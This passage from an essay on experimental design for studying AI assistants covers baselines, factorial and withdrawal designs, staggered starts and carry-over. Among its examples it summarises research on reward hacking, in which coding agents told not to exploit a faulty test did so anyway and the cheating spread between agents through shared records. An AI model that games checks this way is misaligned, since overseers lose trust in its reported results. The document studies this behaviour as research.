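Anthropic changed the shop after it had lost money. People often intervene after bad results, when some recovery is likely anyway, if only through regression to the mean. Some recovery was also likely here because the shop's worst loss came from a craze for metal cubes, and that loss ended once Claudius had sold the overpriced stock.

*The Innovation Tax*, a 2026 study of American banks, shows how misleading this timing can be. It dates a bank's adoption of generative AI to the quarter when its financial filings first mention the technology. Adopters' return on assets had been falling relative to a weighted comparison group. It was about 0.10 percentage points below the group's in the quarter before adoption and 0.30 points above it in the adoption quarter.

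The study interprets this as a J-curve, in which banks first pay for preparations and benefit later. That is possible, but a new technology rarely transforms a bank's profits in the quarter when the bank first mentions it. Banks may instead be more willing to announce new projects once their results have started to improve. The earlier decline also suggests that the parallel trends assumption does not hold.

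Labour economists call a similar pattern Ashenfelter's dip. People's earnings tend to fall shortly before they enter a training programme, often because they have just lost a job, and many would earn more again even without the training. A comparison with the months just before the programme therefore overstates the programme's effect.

The cleanest solution is to fix the start date before seeing the results, preferably by drawing it at random. A date set by an outsider can also work. FactSet decided when to add AI to its platform, so individual analysts could not time its arrival to coincide with their own bad quarters. A company that cannot wait can still check how quickly earlier slumps in a long baseline ended without the intervention.

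### One change at a time, or every combination

Anthropic could have introduced its eight changes one by one and measured the shop's results after each. This works only if nothing else happens at the same time and each effect settles before the next change begins. At four weeks per change, it would take 32 weeks, and by then customers would have changed their habits and the newest model would be months old.

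The order of interventions can also matter. A display of purchase costs might help only a model that is good enough to use it, so the display would look useless if it were introduced before the model upgrade and valuable if it were introduced afterwards.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives a clear example of two changes that happened at the same time. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is checked. Vaid gave coding agents problems that each had one faulty test, which no correct program could pass, and instructed them not to trick it. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the fault.

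When agents based on the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams that shared a record of each other's work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. The difference could have come from being in a team or from a sentence that appeared only in the team instructions, which explained that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests. Vaid therefore also tested agents working alone with that sentence and teams without it.

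| Share of agents that cheated | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7% | 44% |
| In a team, with an empty record | 6% | 33% |

The sentence, rather than being in a team, explains the increase. The four figures come from three experiments that did not all use the same problems, so the difference between 44% and 33% may mean little, but the gap between the columns is too large for the differences in the problems to matter.

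A factorial design tests all the combinations from the start and assigns them at random. It can also reveal interactions, where the effect of one change depends on another. In a later experiment, an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test. After the warning, 20% of agents still cheated when the shared record contained an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the cheat was labelled as accepted. A researcher who had tried the warning only with unlabelled cheats would have expected far less cheating in the labelled condition.

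The effect also depends on the model. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view. So if a company replaced its model and opened a shared record in the same week, the combined effect could differ greatly from the sum of the two separate effects.

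Factorial designs use data efficiently because every observation helps to estimate every effect. With *k* changes, *N* independent observations and a standard deviation of *σ*, the standard errors are:

factorial: 2*σ* / √*N*

one change per group, with one unchanged group: *σ*√(2(*k* + 1) / *N*)

For eight changes, the second design needs 4.5 times as many observations as the factorial design to be equally precise. But the factorial estimate of each change's effect is an average over the other changes, so it can mislead when the changes interact strongly.

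Eight changes that are each either present or absent make 2⁸ = 256 combinations, far more than an office shop could try. A well-chosen set of 16 is enough to estimate the average effect of each change, as long as no three or more changes interact, but even 16 would be a lot to test with a few refrigerators.

### Withdrawing the intervention

In an ABAB design, researchers record a baseline (A), introduce the intervention (B), withdraw it (A) and bring it back (B). If the behaviour shifts as expected all three times, any other cause would have to coincide with all three changes. The Reddit study could have had a second A phase if its data had continued into late March, when Replika partially restored erotic role play. The design assumes that the effect appears soon after the intervention starts and disappears soon after it ends, and that people do not react to the withdrawal itself.

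An investment platform carried out the first three phases without planning an experiment. *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) studied American investors on the platform, which added an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. In *Your Portfolio on AI*, Gupta (2026), who supervised the research, describes how the platform rewrote the assistant's system prompt in December 2025 to encourage it to recommend specific investments, and reversed the change in January.

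| Period | Answers that explicitly recommended a purchase |
|---|---|
| Before the new prompt | 18% |
| With the new prompt | 33% |
| After the reversal | 6% |

The rate rose by 15 points when the prompt was added and fell by 27 when it was removed. If only the prompt had changed, the rise and fall should have been about the same size. Perhaps the restored instructions differed slightly from the original ones, or investors were asking different questions. Comparing the B phase with the average of the two A phases, 12%, gives an effect of 21 points, but this estimate is right only if the rate was drifting steadily downwards for some other reason. A second B phase would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

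Investors' behaviour followed a more regular pattern, as the share of their purchases that went into funds rose by 8 percentage points with the new prompt and fell by 8 after the reversal. This is good evidence that people acted on the assistant's answers, although there was only one cycle and it spanned the end of a tax year.

ChatGPT outages repeatedly take the assistant away for a short time, at moments users do not choose. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) uses unexpected outages to study small investors. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) reports on similar research, in which the match between investors' trades and an AI's reading of company news almost disappeared during outages. Outages show what people lose in the first few hours without ChatGPT, but not what they would do without it for a month, when they would have time to find another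 source of advice.

### What remains after a withdrawal

Carry-over is an effect of an earlier condition that persists into a later one. If the intervention's effect is *d* and a share *c* of it remains after the withdrawal, then:

drop at withdrawal = (1 − *c*) × *d*

With *c* = 0.5, the drop is only half the size of the effect. The remaining half raises the starting level of the second B phase, so reintroducing the intervention also seems to have a smaller effect.

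Vaid's experiments suggest that *c* can be large. In one, a single accepted cheat in the record raised cheating among GPT-5.6 Luna agents by 52 points, to 96%. In another, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalised. This reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Taking the two experiments together, cancelling the acceptance removed 28 of the 52 points and left 24, which makes *c* about 0.46.

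These were separate groups of agents, not the same agents before and after an audit. An agent that had already cheated successfully might be harder to deter. The cheating probably carried over because the record still contained working code, so agents could see how to pass the test even though the audit line withdrew the approval. In a further experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

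Starting again with a fresh agent removes much of the carry-over. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. When the same conversation continued, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for the second difference is −3 to +17 points, so the notes may have carried over none of the effect or a fair amount of it.

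To withdraw an intervention from an agent, a researcher has to clear the agent's context and check what it has stored. Claudius kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit into its context window. If Anthropic had removed Seymour Cash for a month, Claudius might still have been reading notes about its sales targets.

Customers who had learned that Claudius granted refunds would have kept asking for them, because researchers can't erase what customers remember. Researchers can leave a gap between phases, called a washout period, and ignore the measurements taken during it. This works for habits that fade, but customers may never forget a trick that got them a free tungsten cube.

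### Staggered starts

When an effect is likely to last after an intervention ends, or when it would be wrong to take a helpful treatment away, researchers can introduce the intervention at different times for different people or sites. Psychologists call this a multiple-baseline design and have used it with human participants since the late 1960s. If the intervention works, the outcome for each person or site should change when its own intervention starts and stay level when the others' do. An outside event could explain one of these changes but is unlikely to explain all of them.

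Anthropic had four machines in three cities and could have randomized the order in which they came under Seymour Cash's supervision. Four machines can start in 24 different orders, so if the supervisor had no effect, the true order would fit the data better than all the others only about 4% of the time. With three machines, this would happen one time in six, so a best fit would be weak evidence. More sites would help, and *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the experiment had led to AI-run stores and cafés within a year.

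The design also requires that an intervention at one site not affect the others. If the same Claudius runs all four machines, what it learns from Seymour Cash in London can change its prices in New York a minute later. Each machine would need its own agent with its own notes.

Vaid measured how quickly behaviour can spread between agents. In each of 12 networks of 256 agents, one planted agent cheated in every round, and each agent could see six neighbours' previous code. In networks without warnings, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did so three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of agents without one.

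Suppose an intervention raises cheating from zero to 40%, and researchers introduce it to some agents before others. If the agents still waiting copy the behaviour and already cheat 30% of the time, their rate rises by only 10 points when they receive the intervention. Researchers who compare those agents before and after would measure a quarter of the true effect. They might also mistake the earlier rise to 30% for natural progression, although the intervention on the first agents caused it.

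To avoid this, researchers can stagger the starts between whole networks that share nothing, but that leaves far fewer independent cases. Vaid's experiment had 9,167 agents but only 12 networks. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in those where an agent's neighbours were linked to one another. Vaid cautions that the design had little power to detect such a difference.

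Cheating spread widely on the first problem, but when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Within a single conversation, by contrast, cheating persisted strongly. This difference may be partly because the network records never labelled a cheat as accepted. A washout long enough for one arrangement of agents may therefore be too short for another, and the only way to find out is to run a pilot study.

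### When people choose their own start

Baldinger's investors also started at different times, but each decided when to try the assistant. Using a staggered difference-in-differences design, Baldinger found that adopting it raised investment in index funds, relative to individual stocks, by 7.6 percentage points. Gupta puts this increase at about 23% of the earlier average, so the share of new purchases going into index funds rose from roughly 33% to 41%. The increase appeared in the month of adoption and was still there nine months later.

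Adopters had not been moving towards funds beforehand, which rules out a gradual change of taste but not a sudden decision. Someone who decides in March to put their savings in order may try the assistant and buy an index fund in the same week, and might have bought the fund without any advice. No baseline, however long, would reveal that decision in advance.

The temporary change of system prompt helps because the platform, rather than the investors, chose the dates. Gupta argues that it settles the question, but it measures the effect of different instructions on people who were already using the assistant. It shows that the answers influenced purchases, but doesn't show that the assistant caused all of the 7.6 points.

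Staggered starts cause another difficulty when the assistant's effect grows over time. Suppose the assistant raises an investor's fund share by two points a month for as long as they use it. Ana starts in January and Ben in April. In April, both their shares rise by two points, so if Ana serves as Ben's comparison, the estimated effect is zero. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing new adopters only with people who have not started yet. However, that group shrinks every month, and the people who wait longest may have little in common with those who started first.

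Some studies use a predictor of adoption that is unrelated to what was happening when people adopted the tool. *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, a 2026 study of internet browsing, uses the websites each household visited in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to predict how likely it was to take up ChatGPT. Later events, such as a crisis in 2023, cannot have influenced that browsing. The method assumes that households with different browsing habits would have changed in the same way without ChatGPT, which can be partly checked using data from the quarters before its release.

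*AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) matched small Chinese online shops that adopted an AI system with similar shops that had not, and estimated that adoption raised monthly sales by 51.6%. Matching can account only for what the platform recorded. A shop about to launch a popular product might adopt AI that same month, and the comparison would then attribute the product's sales to AI. It is therefore important that the paper confirmed the result with an instrument, a variable that affects sales only through its effect on adoption.

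A company can also choose who gets access to an assistant and let each person decide whether to use it. In *Generative AI in Action*, a 2026 study of Alibaba's customer service, 17.9% of the workers who received an AI assistant never used it, while 6.2% used it in every chat. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not gives the effect of access, without the self-selection that comparing users with non-users would reintroduce. If access shortened the average chat by 30 seconds and made no difference to workers who ignored the assistant, the average saving among the 82.1% who used it would be 30 / 0.821 ≈ 37 seconds.

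### Parallel copies

Researchers control an agent's starting point and can run several copies of it at once. Vaid gave each agent a private copy of the task and, in many of the experiments, the same planted record with one feature changed. The agents could not influence one another, and each new condition began from the same point. Researchers can apply the same idea to an agent already at work by copying a recorded session at the moment of an intervention, as Ding and colleagues did to test their corrective exchange.

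A shop is harder to duplicate because two copies cannot both sell the same item. Anthropic could still have sent every customer's message to two copies of Claudius, one supervised by Seymour Cash and one unsupervised, then delivered the supervised copy's reply and stored the other. The stored replies would show how often the unsupervised copy would have offered a discount, but not how much profit it would have made, because customers could not respond to its offers.

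Andon Labs also has a simulated vending business, Vending-Bench, in which researchers could run all 256 combinations of the eight changes many times. Anthropic warns that such simulations have limits. In the office, employees haggled for months, got bored and moved on to other tricks. A simulation reproduces that behavior only if someone has thought to include it.

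## How long a baseline should be and what it should record

Researchers can rerun a simulation to get more baseline data, but with an assistant in real use they have to decide how much to record before they change anything. More baseline measurements give a better estimate of the trend and of how much the behaviour ordinarily varies. In a randomised study, they also make the estimated effect more precise. But collecting them delays a change that might help users.

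### Trend and ordinary variation

Suppose researchers fit a straight line to *m* equally spaced measurements that scatter independently around it with a standard deviation of *σ*. The standard error of the slope is:

*σ* × √(12 / (*m*(*m*² − 1)))

The table applies this to a company whose weekly sycophancy rate has a standard deviation of two percentage points. The last column shows roughly how far off the company's estimate of that standard deviation is likely to be.

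| Weeks of baseline | Standard error of the trend | Typical error in the estimated scatter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4 points a week | 50% |
| 5 | 0.6 points a week | 35% |
| 10 | 0.2 points a week | 24% |
| 20 | 0.08 points a week | 16% |

With ten weeks of baseline data, the company can tell whether the rate is level or falling by a point a week, which it cannot do with three. It also needs to know how much the rate normally varies, because a drop of four points means little if the rate often moves that far without any intervention.

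Standards for single-case studies require fewer measurements. *Remote delivery of culturally adapted prevent-teach-reinforce for families*, a study of parents of autistic children, cites a minimum of five per phase from the What Works Clearinghouse, an American body that reviews education research. Barnard-Brak, Watkins and Richman (2021), in *Optimal number of baseline sessions before changing phases within single-case experimental designs*, found that estimated effects were less biased with more baseline sessions. According to the table above, five measurements are enough to detect only a steep trend.

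### Precision in a randomised study

When researchers assign people at random, the comparison group already shows the trend. The baseline's main use is then to remove differences between people that existed beforehand. Suppose researchers measure everyone *m* times before the intervention and *k* times after it, and any two of a person's measurements have a correlation of *r*. They compare the groups' average follow-up scores after adjusting for each person's average baseline score. Frison and Pocock (1992), in *Repeated measures in clinical trials*, analysed how uncertain the estimated effect then is:

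relative variance = (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k* − *m*·*r*² / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

The first fraction is the variance of a person's average follow-up score. The variance of their average baseline score is (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)/*m*, and its covariance with the follow-up average is *r*. The second fraction is the square of that covariance divided by the baseline variance, which is the part of the follow-up variance that the baseline predicts.

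A study that measures people once after the intervention and uses no baseline has a relative variance of 1. With *r* = 0.5 and one follow-up, one baseline measurement lowers the variance to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and five baseline measurements lower it to 1 − (5 × 0.25)/3 ≈ 0.58. The number of participants needed falls in proportion, so a study that needs 400 people without a baseline needs 300 with one measurement and about 233 with five.

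Many researchers subtract the baseline score from the follow-up score instead of adjusting for it. With one measurement before and one after, the relative variance of such a change score is 2(1 − *r*).

| Correlation *r* | Change score | Adjusted, one baseline | Adjusted, two baselines | Adjusted, five baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
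| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

When the correlation between baseline and follow-up scores (*r*) is below 0.5, change scores are noisier than follow-up scores alone, because subtraction adds all of the baseline's random error to the result. At *r* = 0.3, a study that uses change scores needs 40% more people than one with no baseline. Change scores are also never more precise than adjusting for the baseline, since the difference between the two variances is (1 − *r*)², which cannot be negative. These comparisons assume random assignment. If the groups differed from the start, subtraction and adjustment rest on different assumptions, which matter more than precision in choosing between them.

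Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, calculated 464 correlations between baseline and follow-up questionnaires in 20 health trials. The average was 0.50, and half of the correlations lay between 0.41 and 0.60. A researcher who plans to measure users' loneliness or well-being could reasonably start by assuming a correlation of 0.5, although correlations were lower when the gap between baseline and follow-up was longer.

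The gains from extra baselines shrink quickly. At *r* = 0.5, adding a second measurement lowers the variance by as much as the next three together, and no number of them can bring it below 0.5, because one follow-up has random error of its own. Extra follow-ups deal with that error. Ma and Wang (2023), in *The optimal pre-post allocation for randomized clinical trials*, give the best number of baseline measurements when the total *M* is fixed and all correlations are equal:

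*m* = *M*/2 − (1 − *r*) / (2*r*)

With six measurements and *r* = 0.5, this gives 2.5 baselines. Using either two or three results in a relative variance of 0.29, compared with 0.35 for one baseline and five follow-ups, and 0.58 for five baselines and one follow-up.

### When extra measurements add little

McKenzie (2012), in *Beyond baseline and follow-up*, argues that one baseline and one follow-up suit outcomes that change little between measurements, such as test scores, but not noisy ones, such as a small firm's profits. McKenzie adds in a later World Bank blog post, *Collecting more rounds of data to boost power*, that two follow-ups and no baseline can be the best use of a fixed budget. If *r* is the correlation between measurements, two follow-ups alone have a relative variance of (1 + *r*)/2, which is smaller than the 1 − *r*² for one baseline and one follow-up whenever *r* is below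 0.5. At *r* = 0.3, the figures are 0.65 and 0.91. McKenzie attaches many caveats to this advice, and a study without a baseline also has no earlier scores for the people who drop out.

Measuring more often does not help if it only divides the same information into smaller pieces. McKenzie notes that three monthly surveys of profits have no more power than one accurate survey covering all three months. Similarly, a company that scores every conversation does not get a more precise average by reporting seven daily rates instead of one weekly rate. To get one, it would have to cover more weeks or make fewer scoring errors.

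The formula also assumes that measurements a day apart are correlated no more strongly than measurements a year apart. Ma and Wang give an example with a correlation of 0.8 within each period and 0.6 between periods. Leaving out a second baseline would then increase the required sample by only 6.7%, compared with 16% if every correlation were 0.6. *Analysis of repeated measures in clinical trials using summary statistics* (Frison, 1994) likewise found much smaller gains from extra baselines when correlations weaken as the time between measurements grows.

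Wrong assumptions about how measurements correlate over time can lead researchers to choose the wrong sample size. Burlig, Preonas and Woerman (2020), in *Panel data and experimental design*, used simulated and real data to test McKenzie's method for planning difference-in-differences studies. The method assumes that the correlation between any two rounds of measurement is the same, and it tended to make studies with few rounds far too large and studies with many rounds far too small. The researchers recommend estimating the correlations from existing data, which a company with months of logs can easily do.

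### Waiting until the baseline is stable

Researchers who study one person at a time often set no fixed length for the baseline. They wait until the behaviour has settled before intervening, because a change is easier to see when the behaviour was stable beforehand. The textbook chapter *Single-Subject Research* traces this "steady state strategy" to the psychologist Murray Sidman in 1960.

A baseline can look flat, or slope in a convenient direction, by chance. *Waiting for Baselines to Stabilize*, a conference abstract, describes how this could bias a study of an intervention meant to increase a behaviour. The researcher starts the intervention at once if the first few measurements happen to slope downwards, but if they slope upwards, takes more measurements until the slope disappears. Over many such studies, the average baseline slopes downwards even though the behaviour was never falling,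 so the intervention appears to have reversed a decline.

The size of the bias depends on the rule for timing the change and on the analysis. Suppose an assistant's sycophancy rate is constant at 30%, and weekly measurements scatter around it with a standard deviation of two points. The company does not want to credit its new prompt with a decline already under way, so it waits to introduce the prompt until the measured rate rises from one week to the next. The last baseline week will average about 31%. If the company compared only the weeks on either side of the change, a useless prompt would seem to lower the rate by a point. The average of the whole baseline would still be correct.

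Swan, Pustejovsky and Beretvas (2020), in *The impact of response-guided designs on count outcomes*, simulated several stability rules that researchers use. Most left the baseline's average roughly correct, but nearly all made its variation look smaller than it was. A researcher who waits for the baseline to look stable may therefore mistake ordinary variation afterwards for an effect.

Lanovaz and Primiani (2022), in *Waiting for baseline stability in single-case designs*, tested whether researchers should wait for a stable baseline before starting an intervention. In two experiments, they simulated behaviour whose first three or five measurements happened to show a trend or a large scatter. They then began the intervention immediately, waited for stability, or used random baseline lengths with the same distribution as the lengths that waiting had produced. The table shows how often a standard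 visual method indicated an effect.

| Baseline | Trend: false alarms | Trend: real effects found | Scatter: false alarms | Scatter: real effects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three or five measurements | 4% | 49% | 3% | 59% |
| Extended until stable | 5% | 68% | 4% | 68% |
| Extended by a random amount | 5% | 64% | 3% | 69% |

In the simulations, waiting for a stable baseline revealed many more real effects than starting the intervention at once, but extending the baseline at random worked about as well. Most of the benefit therefore came from the baseline's length rather than its stability. A machine-learning method detected about 70% of real effects with all three kinds of baseline, so the extra measurements did not improve its detection rate. But the simulations contained no lasting trends. If an assistant is drifting, a short baseline can lead to wrong conclusions with any method,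 and if researchers wait for the drift to end, the baseline no longer shows it.

### Drawing the start date at random

Random start dates prevent the researcher from choosing when the intervention begins, as *Single case intervention research in the health sciences* explains, and they also provide a significance test. Suppose the company lists 20 possible Mondays and draws one at random. It later calculates the effect 20 times, treating each Monday in turn as the start date. If the prompt did nothing, the real date has a one-in-20 chance of showing the largest effect. Watanabe and Nakayashiki did a similar calculation with fake dates for Glasp's website, but Glasp had chosen the real date itself, so the calculation could not rule out that the company had picked an unusual moment.

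*Power of a randomization test* stresses that researchers must list the possible start dates in advance and then draw one at random. The *p*-value is wrong if they would have refused any of the listed dates. Including several participants makes the test stronger. In the study of autistic children's families, researchers randomly ordered the three families in each group and drew each family's start at random from two neighbouring sessions. That allows 6 × 2³ = 48 schedules per group, so the lowest possible *p*-value for one group is about 0.02.

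Researchers can wait for a stable baseline and still randomize when the intervention starts. Lanovaz and Primiani describe masked visual analysis, in which the people who judge whether the graphs are stable do not know whose intervention has started. At the end, they try to name the order in which participants began the intervention. With four participants, a correct guess would be unlikely if the intervention had no effect. A company could more simply set a stability rule in advance and, once the rate meets it, draw the start date at random from the following eight weeks.

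In the dissertation *Impact of a Priori Decision-Making and Response-Guided Decision-Making*, Eyler (2024) compared decisions made in advance with decisions guided by incoming data, and concluded that the design and available resources should matter more than the supposed advantages of reacting to the data. This seems right for an assistant that thousands of people use, because the company can usually plan its release dates.

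### A record to keep

A long baseline is of little use unless researchers know what produced it. According to Waken, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Multilevel non-linear interrupted time series analysis*, projecting a baseline forward assumes that researchers know exactly when the intervention began, that people did not react in advance, that the mix of people did not change in a way that affects the outcome, and that no other event disturbed the behaviour afterwards. For an AI assistant, the following record would let someone check most of these assumptions.

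| What to record | What it helps to check |
|---|---|
| Model version, with its full dated name | Whether the supplier replaced the model |
| Answers to a few fixed questions, asked daily in fresh conversations | Whether the model changed under the same name |
| System prompt, with the time of every edit | Whether other instructions changed along with the one under study |
| Tools, such as web search, and their versions | Whether the assistant gained a new way to find or check facts |
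| Memory state: whatever the product has stored about the user | Whether an earlier condition carried over |
| Sampling settings, such as reasoning effort and temperature (how much chance affects the choice of words) | Whether the same model was running differently |
| Full transcripts, with times | What people asked, and how one judge would score both periods |
| The judge's version and instructions | Whether the scoring changed |
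| Intervention date, fixed in advance, and the time it reached each user | Whether the analysis uses the right start date |

For users, the record should also include the wording and date of each survey, whom the researchers invited, who answered and who left.

Researchers should record the intervention date and the first day of the baseline before they see any results. The estimated jump in Glasp's visits depended on the month the baseline began, so a researcher who can choose the period after seeing the results can influence the estimate. If the release is delayed, researchers should record both the planned and actual dates.

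Full transcripts are the most useful thing to record because they let researchers measure behaviours that nobody had thought of at the time, such as refunds replacing discounts in Anthropic's shop. They are also the most sensitive, since they contain details such as medical worries and family quarrels. A company that has to delete transcripts after a month can first score them for more behaviours than it currently needs, but it cannot rescore them with a later judge.

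### Baselines rebuilt afterwards

Researchers often have to reconstruct a baseline because nobody planned one. A company's logs are the best source for what people typed and when. They don't record users' moods or what users did elsewhere. They include the assistant's answers, but not the system prompts and settings used to produce them, unless someone saved those too.

Outside researchers can ask users to export and donate their chat histories. These histories include conversations from before the intervention, but they leave out deleted ones, and the people willing to share them may differ from other users. For *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, Voncken (2025) surveyed 93 people, 24 of whom donated their ChatGPT histories.

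Voncken's comparison also suggests that memory can replace logs better for measuring how much people use ChatGPT than for measuring how they use it. Typical session lengths in the donors' survey answers and the logs overlapped, and the survey figure was only about 2.5 sessions a week higher. The differences in how people used ChatGPT were much larger. The share for paragraph-length prompts was about 54 percentage points higher in the survey than in the logs, where one-line prompts were far more common. The logs also covered a median of four kinds of task, compared with two in the survey. The study did not link each person's answers to their history, and the groups were small, so it cannot show how inaccurate any one person's memory was.

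The periods before and after an update need the same kind of measurement. If a researcher asks people how they wrote prompts before the update but takes the later figures from logs, a gap between recall and logs like Voncken's would make paragraph-length prompts appear to drop sharply even if nobody had changed their habits. Using recall for both periods is safer, but people may remember the earlier period less well, or remember it as worse because they like the new version.

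A randomised study has less need to measure the baseline and the follow-up in the same way. McKenzie notes on the World Bank's blog that baseline adjustment works better than difference-in-differences when the measurement changes. The adjustment uses the baseline only to predict the follow-up, so the two need not be on the same scale. Researchers could therefore ask people to recall last month's use and adjust for their answers, as long as they ask before assigning the groups. If they ask afterwards, the intervention may already have influenced what people remember.

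Researchers studying the assistant's own behaviour can ask an archived model old questions as often as they like. But without the old system prompt, tools and memories, the model may behave differently from the product people used, and the test leaves out the users' side of the conversation. Companies also withdraw models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so researchers can count on lasting access only to open-weight models they have stored themselves.

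### When the behaviour is harmful

If a company discovers that its assistant sometimes encourages users' delusions, recording a longer baseline means letting more of these conversations happen. The users have not agreed to the risk, and most of the benefit of what the company learns will go to other people. Medicine has the same problem. Frison acknowledges that repeated baseline measurements may be unethical, and *Power of a randomization test* makes the same point about randomly choosing when people waiting for therapy will start it.

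The argument for measuring first is that a fix may not work. If staff introduce a useless fix after a bad week, regression to the mean can make it look successful, and it may stay in place for months. A fix can also replace one harm with another. An assistant that refuses to discuss delusions might stop encouraging them but also stop suggesting that the user see a doctor.

A rough calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. In an invented case, an assistant gives 1,000 dangerous answers a week, and a new prompt will halve that number with probability *p* and otherwise do nothing. Recording a two-week baseline first delays the prompt, which adds an expected 2 × 500 × *p* dangerous answers. But if the prompt is useless, the baseline lets the company find out 20 weeks sooner and replace it with one that does halve the number, which prevents an expected 20 × 500 × (1 − *p*).

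| Chance that the prompt works | Expected cost of waiting | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 600 answers | 4,000 answers |
| 91% | about 910 answers | about 900 answers |
| 99% | 990 answers | 100 answers |

Staff should use a fix at once if they are nearly certain it works, but if they are guessing, a short delay to record a baseline can prevent more harm than it causes. This calculation treats all dangerous answers as interchangeable, and it does not justify leaving a particular person in danger. If someone reading transcripts sees that a user may be about to hurt themselves, the study design should not stop the reader from acting.

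Often the company can release the fix today and use last month's transcripts as the baseline. It can also save the old version and test it later, which doctors cannot do with an untreated patient. These later tests can use simulated users, whom a bad answer cannot hurt.

If only new measurements will do, the baseline can be short. Lanovaz and Primiani suggest keeping baseline sessions to a minimum for people whose behaviour is dangerous, and in a randomised study two measurements provide much of the available gain in precision. Staggering the starts in random order is another compromise when the company cannot reach everyone at once, because a random order delays the fix no more than any other order would. *A multiple baseline trial of adapted prolonged exposure psychotherapy*, a trial protocol for people with early psychosis who also misuse drugs or alcohol, randomly assigns baselines of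 two, three or four weeks. Everyone receives the therapy, and clinicians cannot distort the comparison by treating the most severely ill people first. This restriction is also the design's ethical drawback, and for a dangerous fault a company might reasonably protect the users at greatest risk first and leave them out of the study.

A stopping rule limits the harm that can occur during the baseline. Suppose an assistant is normally involved in ten serious incidents a week, and the company decides in advance to end the baseline if there are 20 or more in any week. If incidents occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.3% each week. If the true rate doubles, the chance that the rule ends the baseline is 53% in the first week and 78% within two weeks.

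The rule also means that a stopped baseline always ends with a week of at least 20 incidents. After a false alarm, incidents would fall back to about ten even without a fix, so a fix made then would seem to have halved them. The company should therefore leave the week that triggered the rule out of the baseline average. The average of the remaining weeks will be slightly too low, because none of them reached 20, but with a threshold this high the difference is negligible.
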